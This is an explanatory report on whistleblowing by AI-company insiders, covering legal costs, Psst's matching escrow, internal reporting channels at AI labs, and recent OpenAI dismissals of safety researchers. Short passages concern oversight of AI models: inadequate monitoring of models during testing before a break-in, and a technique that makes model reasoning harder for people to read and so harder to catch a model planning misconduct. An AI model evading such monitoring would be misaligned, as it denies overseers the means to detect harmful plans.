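These organisations mostly give early advice for free, but AIWI says that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. It doesn't explain how it arrived at this range, so the figures are only a rough guide, though they are plausible. At a hypothetical private rate of $500 an hour, they would cover 40 to 400 hours of work, and 400 hours is ten full-time weeks for one lawyer. At Government Accountability Project's rates, 400 hours would cost between $34,000 and $70,000.

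Besides legal fees, AIWI mentions the costs of relocation and mental health care, and annual income that averages 7–10% less. For an engineer with a hypothetical salary of $400,000, the lost income would be $28,000 to $40,000 a year, enough to exceed a modest legal bill within the first year.

The government sometimes pays whistleblowers a reward. AIWI gives a range of 10–30% of what the government recovers, which matches US statutes. Under the False Claims Act, private people who sue over fraud against the government receive 15–25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it doesn't. People who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can receive 10–30% of the money it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million.

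AIWI's figure for contingency fees looks like a mistake. AIWI says that lawyers receive 15–30% of the government's recovery, and a higher share if the government declines to intervene, but those are the terms of the whistleblower's own reward under the False Claims Act. The lawyer's fee can't be the same, because a lawyer who took 30% of the recovery from a client whose reward was 30% would leave the client with nothing.

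The lawyer's fee normally comes out of the reward. Suppose the government recovers $10 million and the whistleblower's share is 20%, or $2 million. If the lawyer's fee is a third of that share, the lawyer gets about $667,000 and the client keeps about $1.33 million. In a successful False Claims Act case, the company must also pay the whistleblower's legal fees. Most rewards are probably much smaller than this. AIWI puts the average for False Claims Act whistleblowers at about $140,000, which is less than the top of its range for legal bills in retaliation cases.

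### Why contingency lawyers pass over AI safety cases

Most whistleblower law firms use contingency fees to pursue rewards in financial fraud cases, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Intake Review*, a guide from one such firm. This spares the client any hourly fees upfront, but it makes the lawyer an investor in the case. A lawyer deciding whether to take it can estimate the fee by multiplying four numbers:

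expected fee = chance of success × money recovered × client's share × lawyer's share

Suppose a hypothetical securities case has a 20% chance of recovering $20 million, the whistleblower's reward is 20% of the recovery, and the lawyer gets a third of the reward. The lawyer's expected fee is 0.2 × $20 million × 0.2 × 1/3, or about $267,000. If the case takes 400 hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $500 each, the lawyer gives up $200,000 of other income. The lawyer therefore has a financial reason to take the case, but not an overwhelming one.

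Suppose an engineer at a company that has broken no law wants to warn a regulator that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. There would be no fine and therefore no reward, so the lawyer's expected fee would be zero, however strong the evidence and however many people are in danger. A lawyer who took the case would be doing $200,000 of work for free.

Some AI cases do involve money. If a company misled investors about its safety tests, the SEC might fine it, and AIWI lists major gaps between public statements and internal reality among the possible violations. A company that sold a model to the government on false safety claims might face a False Claims Act case. A contingency lawyer might also take the case of an engineer who lost a large salary in retaliation. But this leaves out most insiders when early advice would help them, because nobody has yet fined the company or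 fired them. A lawyer who depends on a reward also has an incentive to build the case around misled investors, even if the client mainly wants the company to fix its safeguards.

Non-profits can take these cases because donors and foundations cover the cost. WHISPeR's *Financials* names Arnold Ventures and other foundations among its funders. Whistleblower Aid represents people whether or not there is money to recover, and spends any legal fees it wins on helping others. Individual lawyers sometimes take cases for free too. Lawrence Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees when Gazetteer SF interviewed him, up from 10 a week earlier. But he is also a Harvard professor, and an insider can't count on him having time to help.

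### Grants, and whether LASST's fund is open

LASST, Psst and The Signals Network all offer grants for costs that free advice doesn't cover. LASST's fund is the narrowest. It can pay for outside lawyers, court costs and responding to a subpoena, but not rent, therapy, security or public relations. The Signals Network covers all of those but excludes long-term living expenses. AIWI lists no excluded expenses for Psst, but its directory describes Psst's defence fund as small, and money for outside lawyers is limited. If an insider faces a $200,000 lawsuit, Psst may not be able to pay for it.

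The funds also differ in when they pay and whether they consider financial need. LASST prefers to pay after the client incurs an expense, which is hard on someone without savings, though it can make exceptions. It doesn't ask whistleblowers to prove financial need. The Signals Network considers a person's assets, but according to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*, it prefers to fund expenses in advance and processes applications in one or two days. The insider needs a lawyer for the formal application, but not for the first conversation.

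Two funds can split the costs of one case. For example, LASST might pay the lawyer while The Signals Network pays for therapy and a few months' rent. AIWI suggests approaching one fund first and letting it coordinate with the other, so that fewer people learn about the case. If time is short, an insider can approach several funds at once but should tell each about the others. Someone who already has a lawyer should let the lawyer contact the funds, which helps protect privilege.

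This division of costs depends on LASST's fund still making grants. Civic Tech Field Guide marked the fund inactive in April 2026 without giving a reason. The directory does make mistakes; for example, its *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* names Psst as the parent organisation of AIWI's guide. AIWI still described LASST's fund in the present tense in July 2026, but that profile carries no date and AIWI last changed its guide in November 2025, so either could be out of date.

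LASST is still active, since its staff signed the Not For Private Gain report in September 2026. Neither that report nor LASST's undated summary for donors, which covers its court briefs, research and public advocacy, mentions the fund. The fund looks more likely to be closed or dormant than open, though none of this evidence is strong. Insiders would be safer budgeting without a LASST grant, and they can ask LASST whether its lawyers still give free advice.

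## Depositing a concern and waiting for others

A lawyer can explain what an insider may lawfully do, but usually can't know whether a colleague has the same worry. Psst's founders think this uncertainty keeps many people quiet. Jennifer Gibson, the lawyer who co-founded Psst and now runs it, told TIME that a worried tech worker probably has worried colleagues, "but nobody wants to be first". Psst built the Safe so that people can write down a concern and leave it locked until a colleague deposits a similar one.

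### One piece each

CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) includes Gibson's example of a story about Meta that never came out. During the war in Gaza, three insiders each had one piece of information about how the company was moderating posts, but they were working separately, two with different journalists and one with a civil society group. The same could happen at an AI company. One engineer might know that a safeguard failed a test, and another that managers saw the result before they approved the release, but neither would have much to report alone.

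Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that companies are making such cases more common by dividing up information. Gibson told Jones that many workers want to anonymously share what they know and keep their jobs. In GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Gibson describes people who sought help and had important information, "but not enough to risk everything".

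Even people who do report may first wait for others to come forward. Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 records about Uber and now sits on Psst's board, waited many months, hoping a colleague would go first. Stories like his can't show how many insiders stay silent because they are waiting for someone else.

### Why two worried engineers stay silent

In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ayres and Unkovic compare people who are reluctant to complain first to penguins on an ice floe. The water holds food but perhaps also a killer whale, so each penguin waits for another to dive. They argue that a first complaint is harder to make than a second because someone who complains alone is easier to discredit or punish, and may be unsure that anything wrong happened until someone else objects to it.

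Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, have both seen their company hide a bad test result, and neither knows how the other feels about it. If only one of them reports it, that engineer is fired and nothing changes, but if both do, the company has to act. The table shows, on an invented scale, how much better or worse off Ana would be in each case. Ben's position is the same with the names swapped.

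| Ana's choice | Ben stays silent | Ben reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Report | −6 | +4 |

If Ana thinks Ben is 50% likely to report, then reporting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 to her, so she keeps quiet. She would report only if she thought he was more than 60% likely to. Ben makes the same calculation about Ana, so both stay silent, although each would gain 4 if they reported together.

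In an information escrow, a trusted go-between holds Ana's report and passes it on only under a condition agreed in advance, here that a second report arrives. If Ben never deposits one, the go-between never passes on Ana's, so the −6 in the table becomes 0 and the other cells stay the same. Depositing is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her. It would still be worth 0.2 if she thought Ben only 5% likely to join in.

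Ayres and Unkovic add that depositors can't copy each other, because nobody outside the escrow knows about earlier reports. Two similar accounts are therefore more credible than a public accusation followed by others like it. A match also helps with the doubt that sends insiders to Third Opinion, since it shows that somebody else was worried. Both people could still be wrong, because two engineers can misread the same test result in the same way.

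An escrow can also backfire, because some people who would have complained openly will deposit their complaint instead, and if no match arrives, nobody learns of it. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this for professors who harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 5% of those people would use it instead, as would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent at first. The chance that a harasser would face an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly three-quarters of the deposits were never matched.

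But investigations fall slightly if we assume that 30% of direct complainants switch to the escrow, or that 70% of victims were already willing to complain directly. The inputs were little more than guesses that Ayres and Unkovic collected by informally asking professors and students. Still, it's easy to believe their general conclusion that an escrow helps most when few people would otherwise speak up and more than one person knows about the problem.

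Fear and restrictive contracts probably keep many AI insiders quiet, so the Safe has potential users. It is less certain that several of them know about the same problem. The founders argue that companies split information so that each insider holds a different piece. If so, two insiders may describe the same problem so differently that nobody recognises a match.

### From deposit to match

Depositors write a description of their concern and choose what should happen to it. The deposit screen, as Psst words it, comes down to three options:

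- Psst's lawyers read the deposit now and give advice.
- The deposit stays encrypted unless it matches another one, and the depositor can then speak to a lawyer.
- The deposit stays private, with a datestamp, in case the depositor wants to act later.

Anyone who asks for a lawyer, whether now or after a match, confirms that they are seeking legal advice, because attorney-client privilege depends on it.

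According to Psst, the depositor's browser encrypts the text before sending it, and only the legal team has the key. The company name and the area of work stay readable so that the team can look for matches. According to Jones, Psst's staff were still matching deposits themselves in August 2025, while the organisation developed an algorithm to take over the task. Psst's *Safe* page describes pattern recognition across encrypted deposits as a feature of upcoming versions.

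When two deposits match, the lawyers decrypt each one whose author asked for advice if there was a match. They contact each person separately, without revealing who the other is. The two may never find out, or they may later decide to act together. The lawyers check the story, help gather documents and discuss whether to approach a regulator, Congress or a journalist. Either person can withdraw at any point.

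Waiting is a poor choice when the danger is close or a legal deadline is running. It can also cost money, since Ayres and Unkovic point out that only the first person to bring a False Claims Act case has a right to the reward. A colleague who files while the depositor waits could take it.

People can get advice from Psst without waiting for others to come forward. It aims to answer requests for advice within three business days, and people with urgent cases can reach its lawyers on the messaging app Signal. The greater risk may be that people feel they have dealt with a concern once they deposit it. They can guard against this by setting a date to speak to a lawyer even if Psst hasn't found a match.

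### False matches and planted deposits

Two concerns can involve the same company and area of work but differ greatly in seriousness. At a large lab, one engineer might deposit a worry about falsified safety tests while another complains that the safety team is slow to answer emails. Ayres and Unkovic consider matching concerns perhaps the hardest part of running an escrow. If the go-between pairs a grave allegation with a minor one, the person who made the grave one is almost as alone as before.

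In the current Safe, a false match does limited harm because lawyers read both deposits before anyone acts on them. Narrower labels would cause missed matches. For example, an engineer who files a failed safeguard under "security" would not be matched with a colleague who files the same failure under "AI safety". The next version of the Safe could miss more matches if it relies on labels alone. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, which describes prototypes that a Harvard University group built for Psst, defines a match as two reports about the same company and the same type of issue.

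Some people may also deposit fake reports to find out whether real ones exist. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) warns that all such systems are open to this. A manager could deposit a complaint about his own department and wait. Psst's lawyers wouldn't tell him who else had complained, but if they contacted him about a match, he would know that somebody had.

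Arun and colleagues would discourage this by tying every report to a real identity, which the authorities learn once there is a match. Psst accepts anonymous deposits, so it gives up much of that deterrent. Nora Trapp, an engineer at the Harvard lab, describes ways to check that depositors work where they say they do without learning their names. In one, the depositor emails a randomly generated grocery list from a work account to a personal one, and the mail server's digital signature serves as proof. This would keep out strangers but not the manager, who works there.

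### Many secrets in one place

A store of unreported concerns is an obvious target for the companies those concerns describe. TIME noted that an opponent could sue Psst for the decryption key. Gibson acknowledged the Safe's limits but argued that the status quo is even riskier. Psst promises to fight any attempt to make it hand over deposits.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unmatched deposit leaks to Ana's company, and that a leak would harm her as much as reporting alone, a loss of 6. Depositing is then worthwhile for her only if she thinks Ben is more than 13% likely to deposit too. An escrow therefore has to be more secure when fewer people use it.

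Arun and colleagues propose dividing each report among several independent organisations, so that an attacker who controlled fewer than half of them would learn nothing about the report or its author. Trapp's group built a prototype of a similar system, in which separate servers each hold a fragment of an encrypted deposit and release it only when enough matching deposits have arrived. With such a system, Psst's lawyers could not read a deposit early, which Gibson told TIME is her aim.

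The work is unfinished, and Psst's *About US* page advertises a contract of about three months for an engineer to oversee the next version of the Safe, which is meant to use secure hardware. For now, a person who deposits a concern has to trust Psst's lawyers not to look at it.

### The odds of a match

How long a depositor waits depends mostly on how many other people saw the same thing and how likely each of them is to deposit it. If there are *n* such colleagues and each deposits with probability *p*, the chance of at least one match is:

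1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten colleagues each have a 5% chance of depositing, the chance that none does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of a match. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of a match falls to just under 10%.

| Colleagues who saw the same thing | Each deposits with 1% probability | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

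Nobody knows which column is realistic. Ayres and Unkovic describe two escrows used for other purposes, with very different results. In a Nebraska court programme, opposing parties deposited 252 secret settlement offers, and one case settled that way. Before a 2004 dance at Yale, 773 people submitted 5,143 "crushes", and the system matched 856 couples. Unlike an AI insider, the Yale students had the advantage of knowing whom to name and by what date.

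The formula assumes that all the colleagues use the Safe and choose the same labels, and that Psst keeps their deposits long enough to compare them. If each colleague has a 50% chance of choosing the same labels as Ana, her chance falls from 40% to 22%.

It also assumes that colleagues decide independently. They probably don't, which makes a match more likely. News of a dismissal, for example, might prompt several people to deposit at once. Suppose half of all concerns lead 9% of the people who know about them to deposit, and the other half lead only 1% to do so. The average is still 5%. But someone who has deposited probably has one of the more alarming concerns, so her chance of a match among ten colleagues is about 56%.

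Requiring more than one match makes success much less likely. Arun and colleagues would let each depositor choose how many reports must exist before anyone sees theirs, and suggest that 50 might suit an accusation against an employer. That is far too many when only eleven people know about the problem. Even if Ana asked for two matches among her ten colleagues, her chance would fall from 40% to about 9%. Ayres and Unkovic found that a threshold of two reports was likely to work better than a higher one.

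People on small teams are the least likely to get a match and the easiest to identify if they do. In a team of four, a depositor who hears of a match knows that it came from one of three colleagues, even if Psst never reveals the name. If the two then go to a regulator and the company finds out, it has only four suspects. Gibson told TIME that the former Microsoft employees Psst represented were safer as a group because the company couldn't immediately tell where the information had come from. That protection depends on many people having had access to the information.

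Combining two accounts can also endanger someone who said nothing. Suppose one depositor knew about a failed test and the other knew about the meeting where managers dismissed it. If the company assumes a single source, it will suspect whoever knew about both.

### What Callisto and Psst have achieved

Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto, a system for survivors of sexual assault at US colleges that is the closest thing to a test of the idea. In Callisto's early version, a student could record an assault and have the report released only if someone else named the same person. Arun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had used it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto website were five times more likely to report the crime than those who didn't. The average time students took to report fell from 11 months to 4.

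These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. People who look up a reporting website are probably already more likely to report, so part of the difference would exist without Callisto. The figures also count reports rather than matches, so students may have benefited from the prospect of not reporting alone, or just from having a private place to write down what happened.

Callisto now runs a different system, Callisto Vault, for anyone with an active US college email address. A survivor enters the state where the assault happened and as many identifiers for the perpetrator as they know, such as a phone number or a social media account. The system accepts about 12 kinds of identifier, according to Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*. Everything stays encrypted until there is a match. Callisto then offers survivors free, confidential legal counselling, whether or not they report.

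By April 2025, people at 477 colleges had created accounts, according to Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025). Callisto's *Our Impact* reports that 90% of users felt more secure knowing that Callisto existed. It also describes clusters of three or more survivors who named the same perpetrator, but doesn't give the total number of matches. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an outside listing, rates the evidence for the system as "Emerging".

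Even strong evidence for Callisto would apply only partly to the Safe. A phone number usually identifies one person, while "AI safety" at a large lab could cover dozens of unrelated problems. But a single bad decision at an AI company may have many witnesses, whereas Callisto can find a match only if the perpetrator has harmed more than one of its users.

Psst's results are small so far. Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, and that 55 people had used a test version of the Safe. The system had matched at least one employee with a colleague who had similar concerns, but Gibson could not disclose the details. Most people had wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, so the Safe has mainly been a way to reach one.

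The outcomes Psst has made public don't show that matching works. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, made a deposit in the Safe and later sued Meta, alleging that it had ignored major security flaws. Psst advised him and helped him find an employment lawyer at no cost to him, but neither Psst nor Baig has said that a match helped. Psst was already representing the Microsoft group when the Safe opened, so the Safe can't have brought those people together.

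Gibson told GIJN that more people needed to know about the matching feature. She hoped Psst would receive a couple of hundred requests by the end of its second year and that more depositors would choose to be matched. Psst (2026) cited Baig's case when it announced her appointment as executive director that February, but gave no new figure for matches.

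## Raising it inside the company first

A match in the Safe can show an engineer that a colleague shares her worry, but only the AI company can quickly delay a release or repair a safeguard. Employers can therefore argue that a worried insider should start with a manager or an internal hotline, and talk to outsiders only if that fails.

### The employers' case

People inside the company have facts that outsiders lack. When Labenz asked friends about the GPT-4 safeguards he had tested, none of them knew that OpenAI had better control measures. Only an informed person at OpenAI could have settled that part of his worry, and it could have taken just a few minutes, but the company chose not to answer him.

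Internal investigators can also answer questions that Third Opinion can't. At Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, the danger depends on whether the safeguards work, and an investigator could ask a colleague to attack them to find out. The investigator might also hire an outside expert under a confidentiality contract. In 2025, four leading AI companies told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that the staff who handle their whistleblowing reports could bring in outside experts without approval and could investigate senior managers.

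Companies can also act faster than anyone else. A manager who accepts a warning can stop a release the same afternoon, while a regulator first has to find out what happened and whether it can intervene. Even in AIWI's invented case, Tom's own team solved the problem once he had the experts' answers.

Some evidence from other industries supports the employers. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page addressed to the developers, cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered over 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. The page also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, which linked a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines. Neither result is conclusive, because EQS sells reporting software and honest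 management might explain both the higher volume of reports and the lower fines. Both studies also concern ordinary corporate misconduct, which is easier to recognise than a dangerous model. Still, they suggest that internal channels can work when a company takes them seriously.

Talking to outsiders can also do harm. A rival would pay for the design of a new model, and a description of a weak safeguard helps anyone who wants to bypass it. An insider can't take back such details once shared, and may misjudge which ones matter. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about this in autumn 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

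These arguments assume that the company will act on what it hears, but OpenAI may not have done so in one case. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, months before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The story is third-hand, since Constantin takes it from a letter by members of Congress who cite The New York Times.

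In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. They had the benefit of hindsight, so the replay can't prove that heeding the warning would have prevented the break-in. If the story is accurate, though, the two employees met every condition the employers' argument sets for an insider. They had the facts and gave a timely warning to people with the power to act, but the break-in still happened.

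### What four companies promise

The Future of Life Institute published survey answers from five companies, but one of them, the Chinese developer Z.ai, declined to answer the questions about whistleblowing. The table shows what the other four said about their policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | No | Code of conduct is public; other policies are internal | No |
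| Concerns covered | Law-breaking, breaches of the company's safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to lower standards | The same, plus misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | The same as Anthropic | Law-breaking |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no stated technical protection |
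| Protection for going outside when the channel fails | Broad | Broad | Broad | Only for reports to a regulator |
| Detail on retaliation | Penalties for people who retaliate | Penalties, and a procedure for investigating complaints | The same as Anthropic | None |

The companies supplied these descriptions of their own policies, which may have changed since 2025. An insider should read the current policies before relying on them. California's 2025 law also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for some warnings of catastrophic risk.

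The policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule, so an engineer there could report a lawful but dangerous release internally. This is an advantage over contingency lawyers and some of the non-profits, which tend to turn such cases away. xAI's policy, as described, would not clearly cover such a release.

All four companies also said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring them to be certain. This should reassure insiders who think they need proof before they speak.

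Promises about disclosures outside the company need more careful reading. Asked about disclosures to regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the broadest answer available, but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. That wording doesn't include journalists or academics who give second opinions. An engineer who saw only the word "full" in a summary of the answer could badly overestimate her protection.

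Insiders also need to know who will receive the report. At least two of the companies let people report to a board member or board committee. One lists only the legal department, human resources, the person's manager and outside authorities. If the manager is the person who ignored the failed test, the only internal options left are the legal department and human resources, which work for the same executives.

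The companies don't promise to act as quickly as the employers' case implies. Two of them set no deadline for acknowledging a report, giving updates or reaching an outcome. Another promises to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and lets the person who made the report go to a regulator if it misses those dates. Even that timetable wouldn't help an engineer who objects to a release planned for Friday. She would have to tell someone who can stop the release, and use the formal channel to put her objection on record.

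None of the four said its policy sets out concrete remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or getting a job back. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will investigate complaints of retaliation and punish those responsible, but a dismissed engineer who wanted to recover her salary would still need a lawyer.

### Why some insiders don't trust the channels

Many whistleblowers try their employer first. According to AIWI, the SEC's 2021 report to Congress found that about three-quarters of the people who received its awards had initially tried to address the matter internally, typically through management, a compliance department or an established reporting channel.

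The figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting fails, because it covers only people who went to the SEC. Suppose 750 people report fraud internally and their companies fix 675 of the problems. The other 75 people go to the SEC, along with 25 who never tried their employer. Three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers have then tried internally first, although internal reporting worked 90% of the time. If instead only 75 people report internally, the companies fix nothing, and all 75 go to the SEC along with the same 25 others, the share is still three-quarters.

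The figure is still a useful sign of what people do. If AI insiders behave similarly, most of those who approach a regulator will already have told their company, perhaps without realising that doing so had legal consequences. They would benefit from advice on how to make that first report, whatever they do later.

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share didn't know of their company's internal whistleblowing system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or even be a trap. One survey respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the internal process.

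AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or what "a large share" means, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation. AIWI also offers an alternative to the channels it criticises. It acknowledges that employees in other industries are often unaware of their channels too. Still, a well-designed channel can't help people who have never heard of it. A policy that forbids dismissal also does little for someone who expects to lose interesting projects and invitations to meetings, because such retaliation is much harder to prove.

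### The campaign to publish the policies

If a company published its whistleblowing policy, an insider who is afraid to ask about it at work could read it at home and show it to a lawyer without wondering whether it is confidential. In July 2025, AIWI and a coalition of scholars and non-profits launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign that asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

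AIWI rates how open six companies are at three levels:

- Level 0 requires little more than a statement that a policy exists, a general promise not to retaliate and a contact address.
- Level 1 requires the policy itself, including whom it protects, which concerns it covers, who investigates, how long they take and when people may go outside.
- Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and the share of people who left the company after reporting.

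OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral all reach Level 0 in AIWI's ratings. Only OpenAI reaches Level 1, and none reaches Level 2. OpenAI's public copy of its policy dates from October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements and before the campaign began, so by these ratings the campaign has not yet persuaded any of the six to publish. But the ratings are undated and may not reflect recent changes. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it expected to share more publicly soon, so its staff may want to check for a public version.

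The Future of Life Institute and AIWI treat Google differently. Google DeepMind told the Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but it also mentioned several internal policies that cover whistleblowing. AIWI gives Google no credit at Level 1. This stricter reading is more useful to an insider, because a code of conduct may leave out the deadlines and procedures in the internal policies.

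AIWI rates only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. Those figures would still help insiders more than the policy text would. An engineer could learn, for example, that 40 people reported safety concerns last year, that the company acted on 25 of them and that two of the 40 have since left. The request is not unusual, since AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also mentions an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google's system among the bottom three. That seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's glowing description of its own policy, although the evaluation may have covered different parts of Google.

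### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

Published policies would still leave a gap between the internal channel and the regulator. Researchers at AI companies often talk to colleagues elsewhere, and a worried researcher may want an outsider's opinion before making any report. OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers in disputes over such outside contact.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to keep future superintelligent systems under control. Woo and Palazzolo broke the story in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, but could not establish what the two men had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK added that the company had investigated internally before firing them.

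Aschenbrenner disputes that he leaked anything. According to the Free Press Journal's summary of his account, he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The disagreement is therefore about whether the document contained anything sensitive.

Woo and Palazzolo describe Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier. Some colleagues may have seen a security breach and others political retaliation. Without seeing the document or the company's reasons, they couldn't tell what they were allowed to send to a friend at a university.

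### The three dismissals of October 2026

The more recent case involves Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

On 1 September, The Information published an article, based on a leak, about the technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps harder for people to read. Safety researchers rely on those steps to notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't. According to the Free Press Journal, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI set out to find the source of the leak. In September its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock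 their personal phones, then to show their encrypted Signal chats.

The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher then at Redwood Research, on Signal with automatic message deletion turned on. OpenAI suspected them of passing on details of its model designs. Encryption doesn't hide whom a phone's owner has been talking to if an employer can look at the phone while it is unlocked.

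The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, the day they took effect according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI said in a statement that day that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and the company replied the next day.

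### Two accounts of the same conduct

OpenAI denied ever dismissing an employee for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). The company said its investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. It also praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the company did not explain its reasons in any more detail.

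The researchers were more forthcoming. The table combines what they wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, with what each of them said publicly.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
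| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, worked with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

All three deny being the source for The Information's article and say the article undermined their work. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak received the reason for his dismissal only verbally. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face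 incident.

The researchers don't deny talking to outsiders, but they argue that they kept to the norms "as they stood at the time", and that conduct the company considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both sides could be sincere if the written rules were strict and everyday practice was looser, which is common in research. The Signal messages might have settled what the three passed to Greenblatt, but any that had already been auto-deleted can't support OpenAI's suspicion or clear the researchers.

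OpenAI's silence about the details has weakened its case in public, though it may have good reasons for staying silent, such as the researchers' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. The three researchers have given an account specific enough for colleagues to contradict, while the company has asked people to trust an investigation they can't see. But the researchers are defending their reputations, and their account doesn't explain the chats with Greenblatt.

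Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin reports that they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered.

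The lawmakers call the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and that their outside contacts were part of their jobs. If that is true, they weren't whistleblowing, and a promise to protect whistleblowers might not have covered them.

The sharpest criticism comes from people with a stake in the subject. Koch, the founder of AIWI, wrote a commentary for Fortune with Amber Scorah of Psst and Alex Turner, who has worked at a frontier AI lab. They point out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the dismissals. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The evidence doesn't fully support this view. Korbak's account does, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it,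 and the chats its security team reportedly found were with Greenblatt, who didn't work for METR.

Their broader complaint about self-policing is stronger. They cite OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, only after outsiders had found them. A company that is slow to tell the public about a known problem may also be slow to act on an employee's report of a new one.

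### What the dismissals mean for an insider who wants advice

Removing sensitive details from a document may not protect the person who sends it. Aschenbrenner thought his document was harmless, and Balesni says he edited material before sharing it. The employer decides afterwards what counts as sensitive, and may be stricter when it is looking for a leak. Unwritten permission can also be unreliable. Korbak had been assigned to talk to METR, but he says he lost his job because of how he did it.

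The three researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Until a company does that, an employee who needs an outsider's view for her work can email her manager to ask what she may discuss, with whom and on which app. This only works if she doesn't mind the company knowing about the conversation. If she wants advice about the company itself, the request would give her away.

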